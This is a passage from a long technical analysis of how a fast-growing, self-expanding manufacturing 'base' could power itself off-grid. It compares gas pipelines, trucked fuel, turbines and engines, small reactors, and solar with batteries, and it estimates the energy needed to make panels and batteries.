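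Developers in Texas can move faster because a pipeline that stays within the state needs approval from fewer authorities. Some now build their own pipelines, and one has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension. But the developer of a private line cannot force landowners to sell a right of way, so a single refusal can make the developer reroute the line.

Trucks can supply a base with gas while a pipeline is under construction, but they could not support its growth. VoltaGrid, which supplied the first generators at Colossus 1, delivers compressed gas by truck. A large trailer carries roughly 10,000 cubic metres, so the reference base would need about 57 deliveries a day, or one every 25 minutes. At 3,200 megawatts, it would need 1,800 a day, more than one a minute.

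Diesel holds much more energy in the same space. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports on an application to run 50 backup engines of 3 megawatts each at another Mississippi site, which would together burn about 250,000 gallons a day. At that rate, 100 megawatts takes about 167,000 gallons a day, or 19 road tankers, and 3,200 megawatts takes nearly 600 tankers a day. Diesel makes more sense as a reserve. A week's supply for 100 megawatts is about 4,400 cubic metres, which fits in one tank 20 metres across and 14 metres high. To use that reserve, the base would need engines or turbines that can switch fuels.

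Wells on the site would free a base from pipelines and fuel deliveries. A good new shale gas well in the United States might produce 0.3 million cubic metres a day, so two could supply 100 megawatts at first. But output from such wells often falls by more than half within a year, so the base would have to drill replacements while it doubled its consumption. At 3,200 megawatts it would need the initial output of about 60 new wells. It would also need drilling rigs, mineral rights and equipment to clean the gas because, as Holbrook and colleagues note, changes in gas quality can force an engine to run below full power. An existing gas field is therefore a good place to start a base, but it ties the base to one region and a declining supply.

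### Order backlogs and prices

Large turbines are the hardest part of a gas plant to buy. GE Vernova (2025) reported that its backlog of gas turbine orders and reserved production slots grew from 55 to 62 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025. Jaffe (2026) put the backlog at 116 gigawatts by August 2026, with deliveries scheduled for 2031. The company had shipped 3 gigawatts in its latest quarter and signed 20 gigawatts of new orders and reservations. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts for its largest machines. At 3 gigawatts a quarter, GE Vernova would need nearly ten years to clear its backlog, so its delivery dates depend on a large increase in production.

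Demand was still rising in the autumn. GE Vernova (2026) reported $18.3 billion in orders for the first quarter of 2026, and a German investors' notice, *GE Vernova* (2026), gave $29.3 billion for the third. Both figures cover all the company's businesses, which include grid equipment as well as turbines.

Buyers who cannot wait have turned to smaller machines. Martos found that planned engine capacity for data centres more than tripled in the first half of 2026, to 45 gigawatts. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to raise production from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres, up from 12 a year earlier.

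An open base could therefore find 100 or 200 megawatts of engines without much trouble. But in its sixth year it would have to add 3,200 megawatts, nearly as much as INNIO made in 2025. The generators would also need transformers and switchgear, which are also scarce.

Martos assumes that a simple-turbine plant costs $1,375 per kilowatt and a combined-cycle plant $2,000. At the lower figure, six 30-megawatt turbines for the reference base would cost about $250 million. Crusoe's order from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company entering the power business, works out to about $1,030 per kilowatt for the turbines alone. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a complete off-grid plant far higher, at about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, which the plant must power along with its cooling. At that rate, the reference base's plant would cost about $500 million to start and a total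 of about $16 billion by the time the base reached 3,200 megawatts.

Faster delivery costs extra. In one published deal, a buyer paid 16 percent above the original price to take over an earlier place in a manufacturer's queue, or 46 percent above it with all costs included. A manufacturing base would be bidding against AI data centres, which can afford to overpay because each megawatt can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year.

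### Could a base make its own?

A young base could not readily make large turbines. The first row of blades sits in gas hotter than the metal's melting point, so each blade has narrow cooling channels inside and a ceramic coating outside. In the most advanced machines, each blade is also a single crystal of nickel alloy. Foundries cast these blades in vacuum furnaces around delicate ceramic cores, and they reject many of them. The alloys contain scarce metals such as cobalt, tantalum and often rhenium. The world produces only about 60 tonnes of rhenium a year. Only a handful of foundries can make these blades at scale. AI might learn the techniques quickly, but it would still need the furnaces, the metals and many test castings.

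Reusing old engines avoids some of this work. The American company ProEnergy rebuilds engines from Boeing 747s as 50-megawatt turbines. Thomas cites a government estimate that retired military aircraft in Arizona hold engines that could supply up to 40 gigawatts, though their condition is unclear and most have been out of use for over a decade. The stock is finite, and other buyers want it too. Designing a new turbine takes years even for a specialist. Boom was already developing a jet engine when Crusoe placed its order in December 2025, and it expected the first deliveries in 2027.

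Piston engines are much easier to make than turbines. The gas in a cylinder is very hot only for an instant, and cooling water keeps the surrounding metal well below its melting point, so ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminium are good enough. A base that could build trucks could probably learn to make most of the parts. Data centres already use a 21.9-litre truck-derived engine that produces half a megawatt. Holbrook and colleagues say such engines are much simpler to install and maintain than turbines.

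A large gas engine with its generator weighs very roughly 10 tonnes per megawatt, so 128 megawatts of them would weigh about 1,300 tonnes. That is a small share of the roughly 36,000 tonnes of machinery the reference base can make in a year. The base would still have to buy or learn to make turbochargers, bearings, spark plugs and control electronics, but many of these are small enough to stockpile. Engines therefore remove much of the manufacturing bottleneck, but even a base that made every engine itself would still have to double its gas supply each year.

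### Small reactors

Nuclear power would end the daily fuel deliveries, but a base could not yet order and install a small reactor as quickly as a gas plant. Russia has run two 35-megawatt reactors on a barge since 2020, and China operates a small gas-cooled plant. Troutman described small reactors in the United States as "still commercializing" in 2026. Meta has a deal with the developer Oklo for a 1.2-gigawatt campus that might start around 2030. Fermi America, a Texas developer, plans four full-size reactors for its own data centre campus, but Thomas judged them years away from permits, and the campus's first 2 gigawatts will run entirely on gas. A reactor also needs enriched uranium, which governments control far more tightly than gas or diesel.

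## Solar panels and batteries without a grid

A base that runs on gas has to double its fuel supply every year. Sunlight needs no pipeline or tanker, but it is available only about half the day and varies with the weather. An off-grid solar plant therefore needs enough panels to collect a full day's energy in a few hours, and enough batteries to power the base at night and on cloudy days.

### Sizing a plant for 100 megawatts

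The reference base uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, an average of 100 megawatts. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes a capacity factor of 28.4 percent for sun-tracking panels in West Texas. At that rate, 352 megawatts of panels would average 100 megawatts over a year.

Batteries return less electricity than they take in. S&P Global assumes they return 80 percent, while Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues assume 90 percent in *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*. If two thirds of the base's energy passed through a battery that returned 90 percent, the panels would have to average 107 megawatts, which would require 378 megawatts of panel capacity. A young base would need few extra panels to offset ageing, since panels lose about 1 percent of their output in the first year and half a percent a year after that.

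Winter matters more. If the panels collected only two thirds of their yearly average in December, the base would need 567 megawatts of them to get through that month, and much of their summer output would go unused.

The minimum battery size depends mainly on how long the night lasts. *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), a study by the energy think tank Ember, finds that supplying a steady kilowatt on an average day in Las Vegas takes 5 kilowatts of fixed panels and 17 kilowatt-hours of storage. The battery has to last 17 hours instead of 12 because panels produce little early in the morning and late in the afternoon. At that ratio, the reference base needs 1,700 megawatt-hours of storage.

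Newkirk and colleagues modelled larger plants for data centres. One design, for southern California, has 515 megawatts of panels and 1,536 megawatt-hours of batteries for a "design load" of 99.6 megawatts, which is the highest demand that the wiring must carry. The data centre's 75,000 AI chips and their cooling would average roughly 75 megawatts, so the reference base, averaging 100 megawatts, would need about a third more panels and batteries.

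| Design, scaled to an average of 100 MW | Panels (MW) | Batteries (MWh) | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, West Texas | 430 | 1,440 | Full power except in long cloudy or snowy spells |
| Ember, Las Vegas, average day | 500 | 1,700 | Full power on an average day |
| Ember, Las Vegas, whole year | 600 | 1,700 | 97% of a constant supply |
| Newkirk and colleagues, southern California | about 690 | about 2,050 | High reliability without gas |
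| Newkirk and colleagues, eastern Colorado | about 900 | about 2,700 | Full power in 99% of hours |

The base would therefore need between four and nine megawatts of panels for each megawatt it used. At 4.17 acres per megawatt, a 567-megawatt solar farm would cover nearly 10 square kilometres. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) gives 19.7 square miles for a steady 500 megawatts, or about the same area per megawatt used.

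### Why the last few percent cost most

A battery that covers the night pays for itself by being used every day, but batteries added to cover a cloudy week sit full for most of the year, so the weather in the worst week has a large effect on cost. In the later version of *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), Newkirk and colleagues found that the cost of off-grid solar depends much more on the dullest five days of the year than on total sunshine. They compared a dry site in western Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that receives about the same sunlight over a year. Power would cost 21 cents a kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one.

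Suppose the reference base has 600 megawatts of panels, which produce 150 megawatts on average, and 1,700 megawatt-hours of full batteries. Thick cloud cuts the panels' output to 30 percent of normal for five days. The base needs 12,000 megawatt-hours over that time, but the panels deliver 5,400 and the batteries 1,700, leaving a shortfall of 4,900 megawatt-hours. Either more batteries or more panels could fill the gap, at a cost of about $600 million. Piston engines big enough to run the whole base would cost about $180 million at the price Martos assumes for simple turbines, and would burn about 40 tankers of diesel over the five days.

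| Way to cover the five days | Extra equipment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries at $125 per kWh | 4,900 MWh | $610 million |
| Panels at $1,118 per kW | 540 MW | $610 million |
| Engines at $1,375 per kW | 128 MW | $180 million, plus fuel |

Even Newkirk's sizes may be slightly too small because they are based on a typical year of weather. When the researchers tested 28 sites against the actual weather of each year from 2010 to 2023, they found that using a typical year understated the cost by a median of 4.5 percent. A base intended to run for decades would eventually face a worse spell of weather than any in its records.

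Cheaper long-term storage could replace the engines. Form Energy makes batteries that store electricity by rusting iron. In *Crusoe taps not one but two novel battery technologies for AI buildout*, Spector reports an order for 120 megawatts of these batteries, which would hold 12,000 megawatt-hours, enough to cover the base's entire demand for the five days. But Form's first commercial installation was still under construction in March 2026, and the company had sold its output through 2028. Hydrogen could store solar energy from summer for use in winter. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen*, a 2025 paper, estimates that storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns would save a 1-gigawatt data centre $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone. Such caverns can be built only where the ground contains suitable salt.

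### What a gas backup saves

In December 2024, five authors from the payments company Stripe, the software company Paces and the developer Scale Microgrids published *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a white paper that brought off-grid solar into the debate about AI data centres. Their model uses a site's weather to calculate the panels' output for every hour of the year. The battery charges when there is a surplus and discharges when there is a shortage, and gas generators start when the battery runs out. The paper uses this model to compare many combinations of panels, batteries and generators and find the cheapest one for each share of solar power.

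Heatmap, a news site that interviewed two of the authors, reports that large off-grid gas turbines alone would supply power at about $86 a megawatt-hour. Power would cost $93 a megawatt-hour from a system that got 44 percent of its energy from solar, and $109 from one that got 90 percent. Zeke Hausfather of Stripe said that costs rise exponentially as the solar share approaches 100 percent, because the builder has to keep adding equipment to cover a few cloudy hours.

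A base that gets only a small share of its energy from gas still needs a large gas plant, because the generators may have to carry nearly the whole load during a long dull spell. The white paper therefore sized them at 125 percent of the data centre's demand. A base that copied this design would have to double its engines every year, just as an all-gas base would, but it would use less fuel. If solar supplied 97 percent of the energy, the rest would equal 11 days of full load a year. Diesel for that would fill about 210 road tankers a year, compared with 19 a day for a base that ran entirely on diesel. The whole year's diesel would fit in two of the large tanks, each of which could hold a week's supply at full load. At 90 percent solar, the base would need about two tankers a day.

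A factory network could need fewer engines than a data centre because much of its machinery can stop. If smelters, furnaces, clean rooms and essential computers needed 40 megawatts, the base could install engines for those loads alone and shut down the presses and machine tools until the sky cleared.

The white paper also found enough suitable land in the American Southwest, mainly in West Texas, for about 1,200 gigawatts of data centres. The reference base would use 3.2 gigawatts after five years, less than 0.3 percent of that. The white paper estimated that permits and construction would take about two years. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, a later article by the same authors in North American Clean Energy, said a project could take as little as 12 to 18 months with streamlined approvals and work in parallel. They acknowledged that nobody had yet built such a system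 on a large scale.

### Costs in 2026

Batteries have become much cheaper since the white paper. Balkan Green Energy News' *Solar has become dispatchable anytime at low cost* reports that Ember found in late 2025 that a large battery project outside China and the United States cost about $125 per kilowatt-hour of storage, with $75 for core equipment from China and $50 for installation and connection. At that price, shifting a megawatt-hour from day to night adds about $65 to the cost of generating it. pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) reports that a 20-year life, 90 percent efficiency and cheaper loans reduced the cost of storage by 35 percent even before equipment prices fell.

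Estimates for complete systems still differ widely.

| Estimate | Site | Supply | Cost ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, December 2024 | American Southwest | 90% solar, 10% gas | 109 |
| Ember, June 2025 | Las Vegas | 97% of a constant supply, no gas | 104 |
| S&P Global, March 2026 | West Texas | No gas, short in long dull spells | 130 |
| Newkirk and colleagues, November 2026 | West Texas | Full power in 99% of hours, no gas | 270–330 |

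Newkirk's figure is more than twice as high as Ember's. Part of the gap comes from Newkirk's stricter target, which counts only hours when the plant meets the full load. But Newkirk's southern California plant is only 15 to 20 percent larger than Ember's for the same average load, so prices and financing probably explain more of the gap. Ember used world average equipment prices, whereas Newkirk's team used American prices and included the cost of replacing every battery after 13 years. Moving the interest rate from 3 to 12 percent changed the cost of the team's solar plants by 27 to 43 percent. The lower end of Newkirk's range is also for a site that runs entirely on direct current, which avoids converting the panels' output to alternating current. Some of the safety equipment this requires is not yet on the market.

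S&P Global estimates that powering a 627-megawatt data centre for 20 years would cost $2.9 billion with a combined-cycle gas plant and $6.2 billion with solar and batteries. Gas power would cost $61 a megawatt-hour, less than half as much as solar. But a single gas plant would be out of service for up to 9 percent of the year, so it would also need a backup.

A fast-growing base has another reason to choose gas. At the price of a plant now under construction in Abu Dhabi, solar power for the reference base would cost about $600 million to build. Six gas turbines would cost about $250 million, and a complete off-grid gas plant about $500 million by Holbrook and colleagues' higher estimate. At $7.70 per million British thermal units, the price Newkirk's team used for Colorado, the gas would cost about $58 million a year. Solar would therefore cost $100 million to $350 million more to build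 and save $58 million a year, a return of 16 to 58 percent. Investing the same money in factories that double every year would return 100 percent. An open base that has access to gas and is short of money should therefore build gas plants first, unless avoiding fuel deliveries is more important.

Newkirk and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for AI data centres because they count the value of starting early. They assume that a solar plant takes two years to build and a gas plant about four, mostly because of the wait for turbines. Once they include the computing lost during construction, solar on direct current is the cheapest choice in 85 percent of the United States, or 55 percent if gas takes three years. But xAI had first power at Southaven in eight months, and Crusoe built the Abilene gas plant in 13, both with smaller or temporary machines. Newkirk's model also leaves out piston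 engines, which buyers now use to avoid the wait for turbines, so its case for solar holds only for a developer who cannot get those engines.

### Three plants as tests

The largest attempt at round-the-clock solar power is in Abu Dhabi, where Masdar, a state-owned developer, is building 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply a constant 1 gigawatt. At the same ratio, the reference base would need 520 megawatts of panels and 1,900 megawatt-hours of batteries. Construction began in October 2025, and Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that the plant will cost more than 22 billion dirhams ($6 billion) and could be completed as soon as 2027. The project has since closed $5.1 billion in financing, according to Mercom India's *Masdar Closes $5.1 Billion Financing for Abu Dhabi Solar and Storage Project*. In May 2026, Sungrow (2026), a Chinese manufacturer,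 announced that it would supply 7.5 gigawatt-hours of the batteries.

The design looks sound, since Ember calculates that slightly more panels with slightly smaller batteries would provide 99 percent of a constant supply in Muscat, in neighbouring Oman. But until the plant runs, it is evidence only that lenders and engineers believe the design will work. The plant will also sell power to a utility, whose other power stations can make up for shortfalls in bad weather.

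Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, has run a much larger industrial load on its own wind and solar power. Its plant at Chifeng in Inner Mongolia splits water to make hydrogen and turns the hydrogen into ammonia. The plant officially opened in July 2025 with a capacity of 320,000 tonnes a year and made its first commercial delivery to South Korea in March 2026. Making ammonia this way takes about 10 megawatt-hours a tonne, so at full output the plant would draw an average of about 365 megawatts, more than three times the initial load of the reference base.

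The plant adjusts its work to the weather. Envision says the electrolysers, which split the water, speed up and slow down with the power supply, and the plant uses surplus electricity to make liquid nitrogen for later use. Envision's chairman, Zhang Lei, said that one ammonia tank holds as much energy as 100 million kilowatt-hours of batteries. In Jiemian's *World's largest green hydrogen-ammonia project starts operations in Inner Mongolia*, he put the price of the tank at 150 million yuan and the batteries at 60 billion. The comparison is fair only because Envision sells the ammonia, since turning it back into electricity would waste more than half the energy.

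This flexibility helps explain the plant's low power cost. Caixin Global's *Potentially Disruptive Green Ammonia Project Officially Starts Production* (2025) gives 0.2 yuan a kilowatt-hour, or about $30 a megawatt-hour, nearly 60 percent below the local industrial price. However, an AI-generated summary published with the article says that three days with no wind and little sun forced the plant to buy electricity from the public grid during its trials. If so, Chifeng has a grid connection and is not strictly off-grid. The case is still good evidence that heavy chemical production can vary with the weather. A base could likewise vary its production of hydrogen for steelmaking, and stockpile iron when power is plentiful.

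The longest public record of a data centre running mainly on solar power comes from Sparks, Nevada. Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, combined a 20-acre solar array with 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries to power Crusoe's computers. Construction took just under four months, according to Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale*. The system was available 99.2 percent of the time over the seven months from June 2025. Crusoe drew on the grid to raise the computers' availability to 99.9 percent (Crusoe, 2026).

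The result is encouraging, but the system had an unusually large battery. Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* gives the original load as about 1 megawatt, so the batteries could run it for more than 60 hours, nearly four times as long as in Ember's design. Even with that much storage, the system was unavailable for about 40 hours in seven months. An equivalent battery for the reference base would hold 6,300 megawatt-hours.

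Crusoe now plans to install nearly seven times as much computing on what Redwood calls the same energy infrastructure. If the load grows in proportion, the batteries will last nine hours, which is shorter than a winter night. With ordinary spacing between panels, the 20-acre array would average little more than 1 megawatt, and even twice as many panels on the same land could not supply a 7-megawatt load. Unless the companies add panels, the expanded site will get most of its power from the grid.

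### Working only in daylight

A base could avoid needing most of its batteries by stopping at sunset, but it would need more machines. Factories that worked nine hours a day would need about 2.7 times as much machinery to match the output of factories that never stopped, or 133,000 tonnes instead of 50,000. Newkirk and colleagues describe a 38-tonne battery container that holds 3.9 megawatt-hours. At that weight, 1,900 megawatt-hours of batteries would come to about 18,500 tonnes, far less than the 83,000 tonnes of extra machinery the base would have to make or buy to avoid using them.

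Nine hours is 38 percent of a day, so if the base did not add machines, and machinery was the limit, its growth rate would fall from 0.69 to about 0.26 a year, and it would double in 2.7 years instead of one. The smelters and furnaces would still need power at night.

AI servers are even more expensive to leave idle. Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of one AI chip at $2.40, its rental price. The chip and its share of the server draw about 0.9 kilowatts, so each kilowatt-hour produces about $2.60 worth of computing. Off-grid solar power costs only 33 cents per kilowatt-hour even at their high estimate, so the servers should run all night.

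A base would do much better to stop for bad weather than to stop every night. If it worked 90 percent of the time, it would take a little over 13 months to double instead of 12, and it could avoid the most expensive part of the solar plant. The white paper included a data centre that used no gas and ran 90 percent of the time, though Hausfather thought the idea was probably "a little too heretical for anyone today". Newkirk and colleagues found that raising uptime from 90 to 99 percent was usually worth the money for AI chips, but raising it to 99.9 percent never was. Ordinary machine tools earn less per kilowatt-hour than AI chips, so their best uptime target is probably lower.

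Cheap machinery that can build up stocks during the day, such as rock crushers or electrolysers, could still stop each evening at little cost. If 40 megawatts of essential load ran around the clock and everything else ran only in daylight, the battery would shrink from 1,700 megawatt-hours to about 680.

### How fast panels could go up

Reinhardt estimates that a steady 500 megawatts takes about 5 million panels, so the reference base would start with roughly a million. To double every year, it would have to install another million in its first year, or about 2,700 a day, and 88,000 a day in its sixth.

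Lifting panels into place is unlikely to hold the base back. Makers of installation robots have advertised rates of about one panel a minute. At that pace, a robot working 20 hours a day would install 1,200 panels a day, so the base would need three robots in the first year and about 75 in the sixth. The base would also have to level the ground, drive posts, dig trenches and connect cables, and slower progress on any of these would leave the installation robots idle.

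Electrical equipment can also cause delays. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* notes that small solar plants use low-voltage transformers, which are easier to get than the high-voltage ones that large plants need. A base could therefore build many small blocks, each with its own panels, batteries and factory, and start each one when it was ready. This would suit rapid growth better than a single large plant that took two years to finish, because the reference base would quadruple in that time.

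The Abu Dhabi project shows roughly how fast a large workforce can install panels with today's methods. If Masdar finishes in late 2027, it will have installed about 2.5 gigawatts of panels a year. The reference base would need to add 2.1 gigawatts in its third year, 4.2 in its fourth and 17 in its sixth. Construction at Masdar's pace could therefore support yearly doubling for about three years. After that, the base would need several projects of that size at once and, by the sixth year, a supplier able to deliver 17 gigawatts of panels a year.

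## The energy it takes to make solar panels and batteries

A closed base has to make every panel and battery with its own electricity, whereas an open base can buy its solar equipment. Much of that energy goes into purifying silicon and making the glass, aluminium and steel that protect and support the cells. In a sunny place, a panel can take well under a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it. An off-grid plant takes about twice as long, because it also needs batteries and extra panels for winter.

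### From quartz to solar cells

A silicon panel starts as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. An electric arc furnace heats the quartz with coke, charcoal and other forms of carbon, which remove the oxygen. This takes 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon, according to *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), a collection of factory data from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme organised under the International Energy Agency. The carbon would release roughly another 14 kilowatt-hours if burned. The resulting silicon is 98 to 99 percent pure, which is not pure enough for solar cells.

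Purification takes far more electricity. In the Siemens process, which supplies about 90 percent of the world's solar-grade silicon, a factory turns the silicon into a gas and passes it over silicon rods heated to more than 1,050 degrees Celsius. Pure silicon, known as polysilicon, builds up on the rods. Each kilogram takes 52.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity and about 6 kilowatt-hours of heat.

The fluidised-bed process grows small grains of silicon in a rising stream of gas at 600 to 700 degrees. It needs only 10.8 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, but it uses more silicon tetrachloride, which takes energy to make. IEA PVPS names the Chinese company GCL Technology as the only significant remaining producer, so the process might be hard for a base to buy or copy.

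The next factory melts the polysilicon and slowly pulls out a single large crystal, or ingot, using 13.1 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. Ingots are round and wafers are nearly square, so it takes 1.81 kilograms of ingot to make one kilogram of trimmed brick. Crushing and cleaning the offcuts takes only about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, and most of them go back into the melt, where they supply nearly half the silicon in a new ingot. A base could save energy this way from the start, because the offcuts come from its own saws and not from worn-out panels.

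Diamond-coated wires then slice the bricks into wafers about 130 micrometres thick. Each cut turns another 50 micrometres of silicon into dust, which is usually too impure to reuse. To turn the wafers into cells, a factory etches them, adds thin coatings and prints metal contacts. *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) gives 16.6 to 19.9 kilowatt-hours per square metre for this step for TOPCon cells, the type now replacing older designs. That range comes from a 2019 study of manufacturing costs, so it may be out of date.

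### From cells to a working array

The table below shows the energy needed to make and install one kilowatt of panels, which cover 4.3 square metres at 23.2 percent efficiency. The figures for silicon and cells are based mainly on the factory data above. The others are rough estimates from typical weights and the energy figures already given for metals and plastics, with 10 megajoules per kilogram for glass. A kilowatt-hour of heat counts the same as a kilowatt-hour of electricity.

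| Step or part | Amount per kW of panels | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon from quartz | 2.2 kg | 55 |
| Polysilicon | 2 kg | 115 |
| Ingots and bricks | 3.4 kg of ingot | 45 |
| Slicing wafers | 4.4 m² | 15 |
| Cells, with chemicals and silver | 4 m² | 100 |
| Glass | 43 kg | 120 |
| Aluminium frame | 6 kg | 115 |
| Plastic, copper and panel assembly | | 65 |
| Steel posts and sun-tracking mounts | 40 kg | 265 |
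| Inverters, transformers and cables | | 70 |
| Transport and installation | | 40 |
| **Total** | | **about 1,000** |

Making the cells from quartz takes about a third of the energy. Polysilicon accounts for the largest share of that, and 2 kilograms of it take almost as much energy to make as 43 kilograms of glass. The glass, frame and steel together account for half the total. They mainly support the cells and protect them for decades, so a designer who wanted panels a base could reproduce quickly would try to reduce these parts first.

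Replacing a solar panel's aluminium frame with steel rails is one saving that needs no new technology. IEA PVPS lists the materials in two thin-film panels from the American manufacturer First Solar, which use a thin layer of cadmium telluride instead of silicon wafers. One has about 1.6 kilograms of aluminium frame per square metre, and the other has 2.3 kilograms of galvanised steel rails instead. At 70 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium and 24 for steel, the change cuts the energy needed for these parts from about 110 megajoules per square metre to 55, not counting the zinc coating.

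A base's first panel factory would probably use more energy than the table suggests. Most of the silicon data come from suppliers to French solar auctions, which favour panels with low carbon emissions, so these factories may be more efficient than average. All but one of the 83 factories are in China. The same collection includes a simulated factory complex that makes 5 gigawatts of panels a year, while the reference base would need about 600 megawatts in its first year. Smaller plants tend to lose more heat and waste more material per panel.

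### Energy payback time

The basic formula is:

energy payback time = energy used to make and install the system ÷ energy it delivers each year

At a sunny site with a capacity factor of 25 percent, one kilowatt of panels delivers 2,190 kilowatt-hours a year. If making and installing the panels took 1,000 kilowatt-hours, their energy payback time is 1,000 ÷ 2,190 = 0.46 years, or about five and a half months.

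Most published energy payback times are somewhat longer. In *Photovoltaics Report*, a July review from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, Philipps and Warmuth (2026) put the payback time at about one year, depending on location. They attribute this to a large reduction in the silicon used per watt. The efficiency of commercial silicon panels has also risen from about 17 percent to just under 25 percent in ten years, so the same area of glass and frame now yields over 40 percent more power.

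The most detailed figures for large American plants come from Smith, Sekar and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems Installed*. They modelled a 100-megawatt plant with sun-tracking panels and found payback times of 0.5 years in Phoenix, 0.6 in Kansas and up to 1.2 in Seattle. Sunlight explains only part of the difference, because they paired Phoenix with panels from regions with low-carbon electricity and Seattle with panels from high-carbon regions to show the full range of results.

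The shortest figure also includes a credit for energy that recycling might save when the plant closes in 30 years. A growing base could not use that energy now. But the study assumed 20.3 percent efficient panels, and current panels are more efficient.

Older figures for European rooftops are useful mainly as history. *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022), which uses data from 2021, gave an energy payback time of 1.2 years for single-crystal silicon panels and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride. European rooftops also get much less sun than a desert plant. The next edition (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each kilowatt of panels yields 975 kilowatt-hours a year, less than half the 2,190 in the sunny example.

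### The accounting trap

Most of these studies measure a panel's output by the fuel it saves at power stations, known as primary energy, instead of the electricity it delivers. Smith and colleagues use this version of the formula:

energy payback time = primary energy to make, install and dispose of the system ÷ (yearly electricity ÷ grid efficiency − yearly primary energy for upkeep)

Grid efficiency is the share of primary energy that reaches users as electricity. The study uses 32.3 percent for Kansas, so each kilowatt-hour from the panels counts as 3.1 kilowatt-hours of fuel. If the calculation counted only the electricity delivered and was otherwise unchanged, the payback time would be about three times as long.

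| Site | Published payback (years) | Grid efficiency | Payback with only the output changed (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.5 | 34.9% | 1.4 |
| Kansas | 0.6 | 32.3% | 1.9 |
| Seattle | 1.2 | 35.5% | 3.4 |

Delivered electricity is the right measure of output for a base that runs on its own electricity. But the longer payback times in the table are still too pessimistic, because the electricity used in manufacturing is counted as the fuel needed to generate it.

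Suppose making a small solar power system takes 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 100 kilowatt-hours of heat from gas, and the system delivers 200 kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows three ways to calculate its payback time, assuming a grid efficiency of 35 percent.

| Method | Energy in (kWh) | Energy out per year (kWh) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all electricity as fuel | 386 | 571 | 0.7 |
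| Count electricity as fuel only on the way in | 386 | 200 | 1.9 |
| Count electricity as delivered, and replace the gas with electric heat | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |

The last method is right for a base that has only its own electricity. The base should count the electricity its factories draw, plus the electricity needed to replace any fuel they burn. Buying gas to melt glass leaves more electricity for other work but makes the base depend on an outside supplier.

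For most of the array, it is reasonable to assume that one joule of electricity can replace one joule of heat. An electric furnace can melt glass with about as much energy as a gas furnace, or less. Making steel with hydrogen takes roughly 14 megajoules of electricity per kilogram, compared with 24 megajoules of mostly coal energy in a blast furnace.

Making silicon from quartz requires carbon to remove the oxygen, and electricity cannot easily replace that carbon. At the rates IEA PVPS gives, making 600 megawatts of panels would take about 2,000 tonnes of coke, charcoal and similar materials. A base that doubled every year would have to double this supply every year too, or develop another way to make silicon.

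The choice of method also affects which step ranks as using the most energy. Polysilicon takes mostly electricity, so counting the fuel needed to generate that electricity raises its figure from 115 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt of panels to about 310, above the 265 for steel. A base trying to save its own electricity could therefore prioritize the wrong step if it ranked them by primary energy.

### A working figure for panels

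The American study's Phoenix result implies that the array takes about 3,000 kilowatt-hours of primary energy per kilowatt to make. The estimate of 1,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt comes to only about 1,800 when counted as primary energy. The study's older panels used more material per watt, and its total includes repairs, disposal and many small inputs that the estimate leaves out.

Scaling up the estimate to match the study gives about 1,700 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt, counting electricity as delivered. The figure for a base using current panels is probably between 1,000 and 1,700, and 1,300 is a reasonable working value. At that value, panels at the sunny site would generate the energy used to make them in about seven months.

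The next table applies the same value to average yields from IEA PVPS for large solar plants. It covers the whole array but not batteries, and assumes that users can take all the electricity.

| Location | Yearly output per kW (kWh) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 810 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 978 | 1.3 |
| World average | 1,335 | 1.0 |
| United States average | 1,541 | 0.8 |
| South Africa | 1,808 | 0.7 |
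| Sunny site with tracking panels | 2,190 | 0.6 |

### The energy to make batteries

Large solar plants increasingly use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which need no nickel or cobalt. To make one electrode, a factory heats compounds of lithium, iron and phosphate to make a powder, then spreads it on aluminium foil. The other electrode is graphite on copper foil. Making synthetic graphite takes a lot of electricity because furnaces heat it to nearly 3,000 degrees Celsius. The cell factory then dries the electrodes, adds a liquid electrolyte in very dry air, and slowly charges each cell for the first time.

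Published figures for the energy needed to make batteries vary widely, and many are for types other than lithium iron phosphate. The IEA PVPS battery data, for example, cover nickel-manganese-cobalt cells and date from an earlier edition. The following estimate is therefore approximate. It counts electricity as delivered and includes the container as well as the cells.

| Part of the battery system | Energy per kWh of storage (kWh) |
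|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate powder | 25 |
| Graphite | 20 |
| Aluminium and copper | 20 |
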